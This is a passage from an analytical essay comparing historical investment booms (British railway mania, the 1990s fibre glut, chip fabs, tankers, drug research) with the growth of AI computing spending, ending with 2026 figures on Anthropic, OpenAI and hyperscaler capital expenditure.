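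The peak shares also don't show the most that a government could spend. In 1944 defence took 38% of GDP, according to *20th Century Defense Spending*, and the Manhattan Project took 0.4% because its plants cost roughly that much. A more expensive project might have received more if the president had thought it would win the war. The United States has twice spent 0.4% of GDP in a year on a single technical goal, both times when it feared that an enemy would get there first. That makes a similar share for AI plausible in a comparable emergency.

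The historical budgets are a poorer guide to how private AI spending will end. The Congressional Research Service made a similar objection to using Manhattan and Apollo as models for energy research. Both programmes had one clear goal and the government as their customer, while energy research had several conflicting goals and had to produce something private buyers wanted. Federal spending on energy research peaked at 0.1% of GDP after the oil shocks of the 1970s, then fell steadily during the 1980s, when oil became cheap again.

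AI companies also depend on private buyers, and they have no agreed point at which to stop. NASA could close its Saturn rocket programme once it had enough rockets for its missions. An AI developer that built the system it wanted would still need chips to run it for customers, and would have to replace them as they aged.

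## Railways and fibre-optic networks, built on investors' money

AI companies have to find private buyers for what they build, as nineteenth-century railway companies and the telephone and internet carriers of the 1990s did. Investors in those industries paid for capacity years before it could earn anything, relying on forecasts of demand. Each boom ended in a crash, although traffic kept growing afterwards.

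### The British railway mania

A British railway company needed an Act of Parliament to force landowners to sell, so the mileage Parliament authorised each year shows how eager promoters were. Construction followed a year or more later. Most of the table comes from Odlyzko (2010), *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*. Authorisations from 1848 onwards come from FRED's *Mileage of New Railway Lines Authorized by Parliament for Great Britain*.

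| Year | Miles authorised | Investment | Share of GDP | Revenue | Revenue per mile in service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1843 | 91 | £4.8 million | 1.0% | £4.5 million | £2,202 |
| 1844 | 805 | £5.0 million | 1.0% | £5.0 million | £2,328 |
| 1845 | 2,700 | £13.1 million | 2.4% | £6.1 million | £2,499 |
| 1846 | 4,538 | £30.0 million | 5.2% | £7.5 million | £2,470 |
| 1847 | 1,354 | £43.9 million | 7.3% | £8.4 million | £2,129 |
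| 1848 | 371 | £33.1 million | 5.7% | £9.8 million | £1,833 |
| 1849 | 16 | £24.8 million | 4.2% | £11.4 million | £1,890 |
| 1850 | 8 | £13.1 million | 2.5% | £12.7 million | £1,918 |
| 1851 | 135 | £9.9 million | 1.8% | £14.4 million | £2,090 |
| 1852 | 244 | £9.7 million | 1.7% | £15.0 million | £2,045 |

From 1844 to 1847, British railway investment roughly doubled every year. At its peak it was more than twice the country's military spending, and nearly all of it came from private individuals. *Leveraging the British Railway Mania* (Campbell, 2010) cites an estimate of 6.7% of GDP for 1847.

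Railway share prices began to fall long before construction spending did. An index in Campbell and Turner (2012), *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania*, peaked at 1,984 in August 1845 and reached a low of 673 in April 1850, a fall of 66%. The largest annual increases in construction spending came after shares had started to fall.

This was Britain's second railway boom. In the first, investment rose tenfold between 1834 and 1839, to 2% of GDP, then fell by more than half by 1843. Many of the lines from that boom turned out well, and Odlyzko thinks this misled investors in the 1840s by making the earlier crash seem premature. A forecaster in 1843 who took 2% of GDP as the ceiling would have been wrong by a factor of more than three within four years.

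### Small deposits and large calls

Investors paid about a tenth of a new share's price up front and owed the rest, which the company demanded in instalments, known as calls, as it built the line. Campbell found that 186 new railway companies had listed shares with a total price of £158.0 million by the end of 1845. Investors had paid only £15.6 million of it, enough to finance between 18 and 19 of the companies in full.

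Suppose a buyer has paid £5 towards a £50 railway share and still owes £45. If the price of a fully paid share rises by 10% to £55, the part-paid share is worth £10 and the buyer has doubled their money. A 10% fall would wipe out the £5. In 1845, buyers of new railway shares gained 107% on average on the first day of trading, after adjusting for market movements. Campbell estimates that they would have gained about 7% if they had paid in full.

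Most of the calls came between 1846 and 1848, when investors had less money and the 1847 financial crisis made borrowing expensive. Many investors sold some shares to pay the calls on others. Campbell examined 971 calls and found that a company's shares fell by 9.7% relative to the market in the week of a call. Over five weeks the fall was only 4.7%, which suggests that forced selling pushed prices down temporarily.

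In October 1848 several leading companies announced that they would not build much of what they had planned. Others kept building because they would earn at least a little from a finished line and nothing from an abandoned one. In 1850, with share prices near their lowest, companies still invested as much as in 1845. Parliament had authorised about 9,400 miles between 1844 and 1847, but the network grew by only about 5,200 miles between 1844 and 1852, so at least 45% of the authorised mileage remained unbuilt.

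### Could investors have known?

The prospectuses of new railways led investors to expect annual dividends averaging 7.9% of the money they put in. The new lines paid 4.6% at best, in 1849, and 1.9% by the end of 1850. Odlyzko argues that investors had trustworthy measures of demand and ignored them. But Campbell argues that railway shares were not obviously overpriced on the information available. At the peak of the market, new railways needed to pay only about 5.2% to match the yield on shares in other industries, and established railways were paying as much as 7.2%.

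The industry's totals support Odlyzko's view. In 1850 British railways had revenue of £12.7 million, or 5.2% of the £246 million invested in them. Even if trains had cost nothing to run, the companies could not have paid 7.9% on all that capital. Some of the money was tied up in unfinished lines, but revenue was still only 7.6% of invested capital in 1860.

The danger was harder to see in 1845, because revenue per mile reached a record that year. It then fell by 27% in three years, as new lines opened and the economy slumped, and did not pass that peak until 1856. Business experience did not protect investors either. Campbell and Turner found that merchants supplied 31% of the capital pledged to new lines, while clergymen and women, the stereotypical naive investors, supplied 1.2%.

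Expensive credit and disappointing income both helped end the boom. Cheaper credit would probably only have postponed the crash, because the railways could not earn what their promoters had promised.

### American railroads and the panic of 1873

Governments in most other countries helped finance their railways. In the United States, federal and state governments gave railroad companies land along their routes, which the companies could sell to settlers or use as security for loans.

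Estimates of the railroad boom's size differ widely. Tunguz says railroad spending peaked at 6.0% of GDP in 1870. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) puts American hyperscalers' AI spending at about 2% of GDP in 2026 and says railroad spending was about the same in the 1860s. The different years may explain part of the gap, since the World Bank also reports that companies laid 33,000 miles of track between 1868 and 1871. Nobody measured GDP at the time, so historians have also had to reconstruct it. Depending on the estimate, AI spending has either matched railroad spending or reached only about a third of its peak.

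In this case, lenders withdrew first. A financial crisis in Europe led investors there to sell their American railroad bonds, and the market could not absorb them all. Jay Cooke & Company, a bank, had struggled to sell bonds for the Northern Pacific Railway. It failed in September 1873 and set off a wider panic. About 18,000 American businesses failed within two years, according to Rapley (2025), an academic writing in UnHerd magazine.

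Many more railroads went bankrupt in the 1890s, and bankers such as J. P. Morgan combined the survivors into a few large systems. The railroads merged mostly to stop competing for traffic on lines they had already built and to make their debts manageable, whereas consolidation among chip makers helped the remaining firms afford the next generation of factories.

### The forecast that traffic doubled every hundred days

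In the late 1990s, carriers raced to lay optical fibre. Many expected internet traffic to double every hundred days. In *off-topic*, a message to a mailing list for network engineers, Odlyzko (2010) traced this estimate to an April 1998 US Department of Commerce paper. The paper attributed it to UUNET, a long-distance internet operator owned by the telecommunications company WorldCom.

Doubling every hundred days means growing almost 13-fold a year. Odlyzko's *Internet growth* reports that traffic was about doubling each year. Over four years, the forecast implied about 25,000-fold growth, while annual doubling gives 16-fold. Odlyzko explained in a later message that UUNET's executives had mostly been talking about the capacity of their own network, not traffic on the whole internet.

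CAIDA, a research group that measures the internet, thinks traffic may have doubled every 90 days for a few months in 1995 and 1996. It estimates that doubling took 12 to 18 months for the rest of the decade. It also gives a check that investors could have made. Doubling every 90 days for six years would multiply traffic 16 million-fold. To generate that much traffic, 500 million people would each have had to receive 1.5 megabits per second day and night. At the time, most users had modems about fifty times slower and went online for an hour a day.

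The claim survived because carriers kept their traffic figures private. The last good public data came from a government-funded network that closed in 1995, and CAIDA says it took five years for the true growth rate to emerge.

Global Crossing, a newcomer that laid a cable across the Atlantic, correctly planned on traffic doubling each year, but this did not protect it from rivals who believed a false forecast. It had expected them to struggle to obtain cable, ships and permits, but they got all three and built far too much capacity. Global Crossing filed for bankruptcy in January 2002.

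### How multiplexing deepened the glut

Engineers were meanwhile making each fibre far more productive. With wavelength-division multiplexing, a carrier sends several colours of laser light through the same strand, and each colour carries its own stream of data:

capacity of a fibre = number of wavelengths × data rate of each wavelength

Suppose a carrier has been using one wavelength at 2.5 gigabits per second and installs equipment for 40 wavelengths at 10 gigabits per second each. The fibre can now carry 160 times as much data, and the carrier only had to replace equipment along the route, without digging another trench. If traffic doubled every year, it would take more than seven years to fill the new capacity.

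The better the equipment, the longer the glut lasts:

years to fill = ln (1 ÷ share of fibre in use) ÷ ln (growth factor of traffic ÷ growth factor of capacity per fibre)

The World Bank reports that carriers were using only 2.7% of fibre-optic lines in 2002. If traffic doubles every year and capacity per fibre stays the same, it takes about five years to fill the rest. If capacity per fibre also grows by a factor of 1.5 a year, it takes more than twelve. If both double every year, the spare fibre never fills up.

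The 2.7% figure overstates the waste. Digging the trench is the expensive part, so it made sense for carriers to lay more than they needed right away. Many put down four conduits, the pipes that hold the cable, and ran fibre through only one. But carriers had borrowed heavily to build networks that would have to earn money long before the spare fibre would be used.

### Loans from the people who sold the equipment

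Investment by publicly traded telecommunications companies rose from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, according to the World Bank. It grew by 21% a year, far more slowly than British railway investment in the 1840s. At its peak, it was 1.2% of GDP, according to Tunguz. By the time of the crash, the industry owed about $1 trillion, roughly eight times its investment in 2000.

Some of the credit came from equipment makers, which lent carriers the money to buy their products. These vendor loans let a manufacturer record a sale even if the carrier had no cash. Lucent, a large American manufacturer, lent to young carriers such as Winstar, which went bankrupt in April 2001.

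Suppose a manufacturer lends a carrier $100 million to buy equipment that cost $60 million to make, and reports a $40 million profit. If the carrier fails after repaying $20 million, and the used equipment sells for $10 million, the manufacturer has recovered only $30 million and lost $30 million. Its other customers are probably cutting their orders too, because they sell into the same glut. The loans made demand for equipment look stronger during the boom and spread the losses when it ended. AI suppliers are now supporting their customers in similar ways.

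Carriers first earned less than expected, and then lenders withdrew. If traffic doubles while competition halves the price of carrying it, a carrier's revenue stays the same and it has no extra money to repay its debts. The World Bank reports that twenty-three telecommunications companies went bankrupt. WorldCom followed in July 2002 with what was then the largest bankruptcy in American history, weeks after admitting that it had misreported billions of dollars of expenses.

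### Cheap capacity for later users

Annual railway investment in Britain fell by 78% between 1847 and 1852, while revenue rose by 79%. Passengers made 30 million journeys in 1845 and 111 million in 1855, according to The Peel Web, a history site. Investors eventually returned. *The railway mania of the 1860s* (Odlyzko, 2022) describes a third boom that added about as much track as the second. Promoters raised the money using new financial devices and opaque accounts.

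Internet traffic also kept growing through the telecommunications crash. Buyers of bankrupt networks paid far less than the original investors had, so they could profitably charge less for capacity. Later internet companies benefited from the low prices. But much of the fibre laid around 2000 was probably never used, because manufacturers had developed better fibre by the time carriers needed more. Carriers sometimes pushed the new fibre through the empty conduits, so the conduits proved more useful than the original cable.

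People often cite such leftover infrastructure to argue that bubbles do some good. Harford (2025), in *Are bubbles good, actually?*, put this argument to three historians of bubbles, Odlyzko, William Quinn and John Turner, and found them less enthusiastic about the railway mania. In 1855 The Economist praised British railways as engineering but wrote that "commercially, they are great failures." Passengers got a network that investors probably would not have financed if they had known the returns.

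### How well the comparison fits AI

The World Bank sees the same pattern of high expectations, heavy investment and debt in AI. It stresses that the earlier technologies worked but their builders invested too much, and it thinks a crash in AI depends mainly on whether demand matches investment. It also compares the hundred-day claim with a 2018 OpenAI analysis that found compute doubling at almost the same rate, every 3.4 months. The World Bank calls this growth in demand, but OpenAI measured the compute used in the largest training runs. Developers chose the size of those runs, so their growth was not evidence of what customers would pay for.

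A common objection to the comparison, raised by Rapley, is that AI investors are buying assets that will not last. Nineteenth-century American railroads are still in use, but he notes that Nvidia guarantees its AI chips for only five years. At the depreciation rate Cottier and colleagues used, a chip is worth 20% of its original price after five years. If demand arrived five years late, a railway could still carry the traffic on its old track, but an AI company would own chips that newer chips had made uncompetitive. The buildings and power connections would keep more of their value, like the conduits.

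The short life of chips makes a crash worse for investors, but it could also shorten the slump in construction. Unused track or fibre can compete with new capacity for decades, whereas old chips become too expensive to run. Their owners then have to replace them or leave the business, so a glut can clear even if demand grows slowly.

AI companies also have less reason than fibre carriers to hold spare capacity. An extra strand costs little once a trench is open, whereas an idle chip quickly loses value. Low use of chips would therefore be a stronger warning than the 2.7% figure was for fibre. High use would offer limited reassurance, because a busy chip may not be earning money. In 2024 OpenAI used most of its compute for research and development, which investors funded in the hope of later sales. High revenue can also be a poor guide, since Britain's railways were earning record revenue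 per mile in the year their shares peaked.

Better software could prolong a glut of AI chips, as multiplexing prolonged the fibre glut. Suppose half of all chips fell idle, nobody bought more, and the amount of work each chip could do running AI agents kept growing about 1.8-fold a year, as it has recently. If demand for this work grew 4.6-fold a year, as fast as the world's capacity for it has recently grown, the idle chips would be back in use within nine months. If demand only doubled each year, this would take more than six years, and most of the chips would be obsolete by then.

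## What the past cases share and where they differ

The table compares ten of the cost curves from the preceding sections.

| What grew | Growth per year | Who paid | Peak share of the payer's income | What ended or sustained it | Performance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a leading chip factory | 16–17%, 1970–2024 | Chip buyers | 52.5% of TSMC's revenue (2021) | Rising sales, shared factories and fewer builders sustained it | Still improving, but more slowly |
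| Price of a leading particle accelerator | 14%, 1961–2001 | Governments | About a third of the world's particle physics budget for ten years (LHC) | Flat research budgets | Energy record rose much more slowly |
| Size of the largest coal-fired unit | 8.5%, 1955–1973 | Electricity customers | Unknown | Breakdowns, then slow demand | Size and efficiency stayed flat |
| Cost per kilowatt of French reactors | 5.6%, 1974–1990 | EDF's customers, with state backing | Unknown, but debt neared twice annual revenue | Too much capacity | After four more reactors, no new French project until 2007 |
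| Cost of the largest British warship | 9%, 1906–1920 | Taxpayers | Just over 2% of national product for the whole navy (1914) | Treaty of 1922 | Size frozen, then a jump in the late 1930s |
| Price of a US fighter | 4%, since 1980 | US defence budget | 0.02% for one aircraft | Smaller orders sustained it | Still improving |
| Manhattan Project budget | Rose to a peak in two years | US government | 1.0% of federal spending (1944) | Goal reached | More and cheaper bombs |
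| Apollo budget | Rose to a peak in five years | US government | 2.2% of federal spending (1966) | Goal reached | Landings stopped |
| British railway investment | 106%, 1844–1847 | Private investors | 7.3% of GDP (1847) | Expensive credit and poor returns | Traffic nearly quadrupled in ten years |
| US telecommunications investment | 21%, 1995–2000 | Shareholders and lenders | 1.2% of GDP (2000) | Low income, then lenders withdrew | Traffic kept growing |

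The growth rates are only roughly comparable because most include inflation, the reactor figure does not, and the coal figure measures size instead of cost. The table uses GDP in place of the incomes of railway and telecommunications investors, which nobody recorded.

The percentage of a budget at which payers refuse to spend more varies from case to case. TSMC spent more than half its revenue on new plant in one year, while particle physicists never got more than a tiny share of any government's budget. Leaving aside the Manhattan Project and Apollo, which started from nothing, only chip factories and accelerators became more than ten times as expensive over the periods shown, and both increases took decades.

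### Fewer builders, larger budgets

If technology alone sets the smallest efficient size of a firm, a larger market has room for more firms. Kwoka and White (2000), in *The New Industrial Organization and Small Business*, give the traditional formula:

number of firms = size of the market ÷ smallest efficient size of a firm

If an efficient firm needs $2 billion in sales, a $20 billion market has room for ten firms, and a market twice that size has room for twenty. The economist John Sutton called the costs that make those sales necessary exogenous sunk costs. They are sunk because a firm cannot recover them when it leaves the industry, and exogenous because the technology determines them.

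Sutton's theory of endogenous sunk costs covers industries where firms choose how much to sink into things like research or advertising to attract customers. If one firm spends more, its rivals have to match it or lose sales. Extra spending is more rewarding in a larger market, so the minimum size of a viable firm grows with the market. Suppose competition always pushes that minimum up to a tenth of the market. If market sales double from $20 billion to $40 billion, a viable firm needs $4 billion in sales instead of $2 billion and has to spend twice as much, so there is still room for only ten firms.

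American brewing had over 400 companies in 1947, and the largest four held 21% of the market. Over the next 35 to 40 years, sales more than doubled, yet about 85% of the companies disappeared and the top four's share reached 87%. Kwoka and White report that changes in production technology could explain at most a fourfold increase in firm size, but the top four grew more than eightfold on average. They suggest that advertising was the endogenous cost. Sutton tested the endogenous-cost theory on twenty food and drink markets in six countries, and *Innovation and Market Structure* (Marín Uribe and Siotis, 2002) found strong support for it in the chemical industry. Ellickson found that four to six supermarket firms took most of the sales in each of 51 local markets, regardless of the market's size.

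Chip making fits the theory well because customers reward the firm with the best process. Growth in the chip market could therefore pay for more expensive factories without attracting new manufacturers. But when costs grow faster than the market, some manufacturers have to leave, which helps the rest only temporarily.

Suppose four builders each have $10 billion a year to spend on leading projects. If their combined budget stays the same, two survivors would have $20 billion each and a sole survivor would have $40 billion, after which no further consolidation is possible. When the cost of a leading project grows by 14% a year, each halving of the number of builders covers just over five years of growth. If costs grow 3.5-fold a year, as AI training costs do, each halving covers less than seven months.

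Thompson and Spanuth (2021), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, did this calculation for chip makers. The fixed costs of leading-edge manufacturing rose by 13% a year while the chip market grew by 5%. Between about 2002 and 2016, the number of leading-edge manufacturers fell from 25 to four, which raised the average manufacturer's market share by 14% a year. On average, this more than made up for costs growing faster than the market. But Intel gained much less from its rivals' exits because it already dominated the market. Over a decade, its fixed costs rose from 60% of its variable costs to over 100%.

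Thompson and Spanuth projected that the leading edge would support only one manufacturer by sometime between 2026 and 2032. They did not expect this to happen, and argued that manufacturers would instead have to release new generations more slowly. Three manufacturers are still competing in late 2026. New generations are arriving more slowly, but sales have grown much faster than 5% a year, largely because of AI.

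In the other cases in the table, consolidation did less to prolong the cost curve. Closing rival accelerators freed too little money to double the budget of each one that remained. American defence firms merged because orders had fallen, and American railroads merged because they had gone bankrupt. Consolidation seems to prolong a cost curve only where customers keep increasing their spending.

### When lenders prolong growth

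Lenders are most useful to a builder that already has a large customer, as TSMC did when it borrowed to make Apple's processors, or state backing, as EDF did. Telecommunications carriers, by contrast, borrowed against traffic forecasts.

Borrowing also makes a drop in investment more sudden. Suppose a builder has $10 billion a year left after running costs, and borrows another $10 billion each year at 8% interest without repaying any of it. In the third year it pays $1.6 billion in interest and invests $18.4 billion. If lenders then refuse new loans, in the fourth year it pays $2.4 billion in interest and can invest only $7.6 billion, 59% less than the year before, although its income has not changed.

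British railway investment fell by more than three-quarters after 1847, whereas TSMC, which pays for most of its plant from its own income, cut capital spending by only about a fifth between 2022 and 2024.

Builders may borrow early even when they know the danger. *The AI investment race* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, models firms competing for a few dominant positions. Each commits money early to get a head start, and together they invest too much. In this model, larger booms lead to deeper busts. Debt and circular financing, in which companies in the same boom fund one another, make a bust more likely. One firm's failure can also spread to others, particularly when the network of firms is more concentrated. Consolidation could therefore help builders afford larger projects while making a financial crisis among them worse.

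Money that investors have already committed can delay the end of a boom, as the instalments owed on British railway shares did. Construction spending was therefore a poor guide to investors' confidence for two years after share prices peaked.

### When governments add money and when they replace customers

Governments were the only buyers of battleships, Moon landings and high-energy physics, whereas public money for chip making and electricity added to what private customers already paid.

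Public support can also be accidental. The International Transport Forum's *The Impact of Mega-Ships* (2015) describes how container lines kept ordering larger ships because each feared falling behind its competitors. Doubling the maximum ship size over a decade had cut ship costs per container by about a third. The savings from the newest generation were four to six times smaller than those from the previous generation, and about 60% of them came from more efficient engines, not from size. Ports had to dredge channels, strengthen quays and buy taller cranes to handle the larger ships. Taxpayers in many countries bore a substantial share of these costs, so the lines could order larger ships without paying the full cost of using them.

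The limit on private spending rises when customers buy more, while the limit on public spending depends on what else the government wants to fund and may not rise even if a project succeeds. Fear of an enemy can raise the public limit very quickly, as it did for the Manhattan Project, but a legislature can also end a project with a single vote, as Congress did with the Superconducting Super Collider. Private projects rarely lose all their customers in the same month, but they sometimes lose all their lenders that quickly.

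### Spending and performance can stop separately

Spending on British railways and American telecommunications collapsed while use of the networks kept growing. Total spending on each type of fighter stayed roughly flat for decades, yet the best aircraft kept improving. Coal-fired units stopped getting more efficient in the late 1950s, about fifteen years before they stopped getting larger, so utilities kept paying for size after its main benefit had gone. The Washington treaty stopped the growth of battleships along with their budgets. It is the only case in the table where those paying deliberately limited performance.

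Endings were abrupt where a single decision, such as a treaty or a vote in Congress, controlled all the money, or where many lenders lost confidence together. They were more gradual where customers reduced their orders one by one, or where a government wanted to protect jobs. France took years to wind down its reactor programme. Apollo's budget also fell gradually, but in that case it was because engineers had finished most of the expensive work.

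The ten cases suggest that a cost curve continues as long as the payer's income keeps up and larger or better units are still worth their price. Two other industries provide a rough check on this.

### Supertankers

Tankers grew for much the same reason as power stations. Time magazine reported that the Tokyo Maru, a 150,000-ton tanker then the largest ship afloat, could carry oil from the Persian Gulf to Japan for $2 a ton, compared with $3 for a 75,000-ton ship and $4 for a 45,000-ton ship. The Tokyo Maru was only slightly cheaper to build per ton, but it needed no more crew than a tanker a ninth of its size. Closures of the Suez Canal also forced ships to take the long route around Africa, which made low running costs more valuable.

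According to The Motorship's *Size and safety set tanker trends*, the largest tanker of 1928 could carry 24,185 tons and held the record for 14 years. The first tanker able to carry 100,000 tons appeared in 1959, according to The Geography of Transport Systems' *Comparison between a Contemporary and a Second World War Tanker*. The Seawise Giant, delivered in 1979, could carry almost 565,000 tons. From 1959 to 1979, the record capacity grew by 9% a year, doubling every eight years.

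Falling demand ended the tanker boom. Fesharaki and Isaak's *Oil Transport* reports that tanker tonnage on order peaked in 1973. War in the Middle East then drove up the price of oil, and Marine Link's *Creating the VLCC* (1999) says that nobody wanted two-thirds of the new ships. About half of the largest class was still out of service in the mid-1980s, according to Vielvoye's *World Tanker Industry Maintains Momentum from Persian Gulf War* (1991). The Seawise Giant set its size record six years after orders peaked because ships already planned or under construction kept arriving.

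Oil demand later recovered and by 2024 was almost double its 1973 level, but tankers never regained their record size. Argus Media (2024) reports that more than 20 years passed before anyone ordered another ship of the largest class, and that owners converted most of those later ships to floating storage within a decade. The ships were too wide for even the enlarged Panama Canal and could use the Suez Canal only without cargo. Fesharaki and Isaak write that oil exporters also had little reason to adapt their terminals and cargo sizes to giant ships, so owners ordered smaller ones.

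Tankers, like coal-fired units, stopped getting bigger when demand was weak, and practical drawbacks kept their size from recovering. The tanker case supports the general pattern, but it can be explained without consolidation or public money.

### Drug development

In drug development, spending kept rising although each dollar bought less. In *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* ("Eroom" is "Moore" backwards), Scannell found that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research fell about a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. The cost per drug therefore grew by about 8% a year, doubling every nine years.

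The cost of developing a new drug is less certain than its trend. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* cites a median cost of $985 million for 63 drugs approved between 2009 and 2018, mostly from small and medium-sized companies. Another estimate, based on confidential data from ten large companies, puts the average at about $2.8 billion.

Regulators approved 20 to 30 drugs a year for most of this period, so total research spending also rose roughly a hundredfold. Growing profits paid for this increase, but research also took a larger share of them. In the early 1960s companies spent about a third of their profits before research costs on research, and today they spend more than half. Returns to investors have fallen since around 2000 to roughly the level of other industries.

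That fits the importance of the payer's income, but it challenges the idea that builders stop when engineering gains run out. In an interview that *Cancer medicines* quotes, Scannell argued that a few very profitable drugs earn much of the industry's money, so companies find it hard to leave while others are succeeding. Investors may keep funding a field with poor average returns if the most successful companies earn enough.

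The long decline in new drugs approved per research dollar ended around 2010, and approvals have since roughly doubled. Genetic methods helped researchers choose better treatments, particularly for rare diseases. But each new drug now suits fewer patients on average, so the number of approvals overstates the improvement.

### How much twelve cases can prove

The twelve cases are well known because something dramatic happened, such as a crash, a Moon landing or fifty years of better chips, so they are not a random sample. Scannell describes the same problem in drug research, where companies attract attention after a lucky success and then fall back towards the average. A sample of well-known companies can therefore show declining productivity even if productivity across the industry has not changed. Technologies that became famous for growing unusually fast would likewise tend to slow down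 afterwards, whatever the people paying for them did.

The choice of precedents can decide the conclusion. The BIS working paper compares AI with American canals in the 1830s, British railways in the 1840s and the dotcom boom, according to Central Banking's *Race for investment could turn AI boom into bust*. All three ended in sharp corrections. The BIS's 2026 annual report, quoted in Fortune (2026), likewise says that earlier investment booms ended in reversals and recessions. These comparisons show how a boom can fail, but not how often booms fail, because they include only booms that crashed. Someone who started from chip factories instead would expect growth to last for decades.

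The causes also overlap. Recession and a treaty both restrained battleship building, and historians still disagree about how much technology and demand each did to stop coal-fired units from growing. Choosing one main cause for each case is a judgement, and it is easier to make in hindsight. The cases are also not independent, because the 1973 oil shock hit both power stations and tankers. Their similar endings are therefore weaker evidence than two unrelated cases would be.

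None of the twelve past cases doubled its spending every year for eight years, whereas the cost of frontier AI training grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016 to 2023. Even if the twelve were a random sample of technologies, this result would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with up to 22% of technologies sustaining such growth.

How fast a cost grows also affects which remedies can work. At 9% a year, a cost takes about 27 years to grow tenfold, which leaves time for firms to merge, engineers to find cheaper designs and governments to negotiate. At 3.5-fold growth a year, it takes 22 months, slightly less time than it takes to build a gigawatt-scale data centre.

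## Who pays for AI computing and what could stop them

AI developers pay for computing with money from customers, shareholders and lenders. Past cost curves lasted as long as the payer's income kept up. AI revenue has grown extremely fast, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, the two leading independent developers, covers its costs from sales yet.

### Revenue and the commitments made against it

The figures below are for July to September 2026 and come from Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, and Dina (2026), *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*.

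| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Compared with the previous quarter | up 47% | up almost 50% |
| Compared with a year earlier | 12 times | almost 3 times |
| Operating result | loss of $567 million | unknown |
| Adjusted operating result | profit of about $2.5 billion | loss of $10.9 billion |

The revenues are not directly comparable, because Anthropic counts sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales. The adjusted results also leave out some expenses. Anthropic's excludes pay in shares and a $2.0 billion charge for matching its employees' donations to charity. If only the donation charge were excluded, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The company also blamed its operating loss on $5.0 billion of computing that it rented at short notice, at much higher prices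 than it pays under long contracts.

OpenAI spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue, down from $2.50 in the previous quarter. Its total loss still grew because revenue rose faster than the loss per dollar of revenue fell.

Anthropic has promised to spend far more than it earns. Its filing of 2 November listed $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. An amendment eight days later raised the total to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Most of the rest is due between 2031 and 2045.

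From October 2027 to the end of 2030, the commitments average about $117 billion a year. Anthropic spent nearly 60% of its revenue on compute in the third quarter of 2026. To pay $117 billion a year without raising that share, it would need annual revenue of about $200 billion, three times its third-quarter pace. That would take under nine months if revenue keeps growing by 47% a quarter, but almost three years if growth slows to 47% a year.

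Customers have committed to pay Anthropic much less than it has committed to pay for computing. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about 80% of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use. Many of them can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. In June the company had contracts for about $10.8 billion of future revenue, and it now offers discounts to customers who commit to a minimum for several years.

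Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that the company has to arrange computing years before it knows how much revenue it will bring in. He said the company plans around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, one it expects to beat about nine times out of ten.

The $900.9 billion total is not entirely firm. The newsletter article *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) counts $213.8 billion of arrangements that allow early termination or depend on a supplier's own financing, buildings or permits. Either Anthropic or SpaceX, which owns xAI, can end SpaceX's supply of computing on 90 days' notice. But Anthropic also expects to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion for computing that the stated commitments leave out, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

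Anthropic has enough money to pay for its commitments until the first half of 2029 if its sales cover only its other costs. On 20 November it announced that it had received about $91.6 billion, before fees, from its first public share sale (Anthropic, 2026). It sold another $26.0 billion of shares to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, which supply chips or computing. At the end of September it already had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Together these come to about $264 billion.

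### Hyperscalers spend more than their businesses bring in

Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their computing, so other companies usually have to buy the machines first. The largest buyers are the hyperscalers. Two forecasts of their capital expenditure cover different companies. The credit rating agency S&P Global Ratings counts Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX. TrendForce, a market research firm quoted in Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*, leaves out SpaceX and adds four Chinese companies. The 2025 figures are calculated from the growth each forecaster reports.

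| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P, six American companies | about $450 billion | – | $1.3 trillion |
| TrendForce, nine companies | about $465 billion | $957 billion | over $1.5 trillion |

Operating cash flow is the cash a company's ordinary business brings in before it buys long-lived assets. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that the combined capital expenditure of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of that year. *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027* (Gibson, 2026) reports that S&P expects each of the six companies in its forecast to spend more than its operations bring in during both 2026 and 2027. S&P does not expect them to recover until 2029.

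Over the year to September 2026, Amazon spent $42.4 billion more than its operations brought in, according to the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai. Amazon expects capital expenditure of $220 billion in 2026, and analysts expect more than $300 billion in 2027. It plans to borrow up to $80 billion against the hardware it buys. By the end of August, the six companies in S&P's group had raised over $400 billion in debt and equity during the year, almost all of it for AI infrastructure.

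S&P's long-range forecast implies that growth in AI spending will slow sharply after 2027. S&P expects the six companies to invest more than $7 trillion in data centres and AI from 2025 to 2030. If their spending grows steadily between 2025 and 2027, they will spend about $2.5 trillion in those three years. That leaves roughly $1.5 trillion a year for 2028 to 2030, only slightly more than in 2027. If spending instead kept growing by 70% a year, as it does between 2025 and 2027 in S&P's figures, it would total $12 trillion in the last three years alone. S&P generally assumes in its models that capital expenditure will grow more slowly from 2028 while revenue grows faster. A company that has to borrow in the meantime depends on that faster revenue growth.

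### Borrowing on a supplier's guarantee

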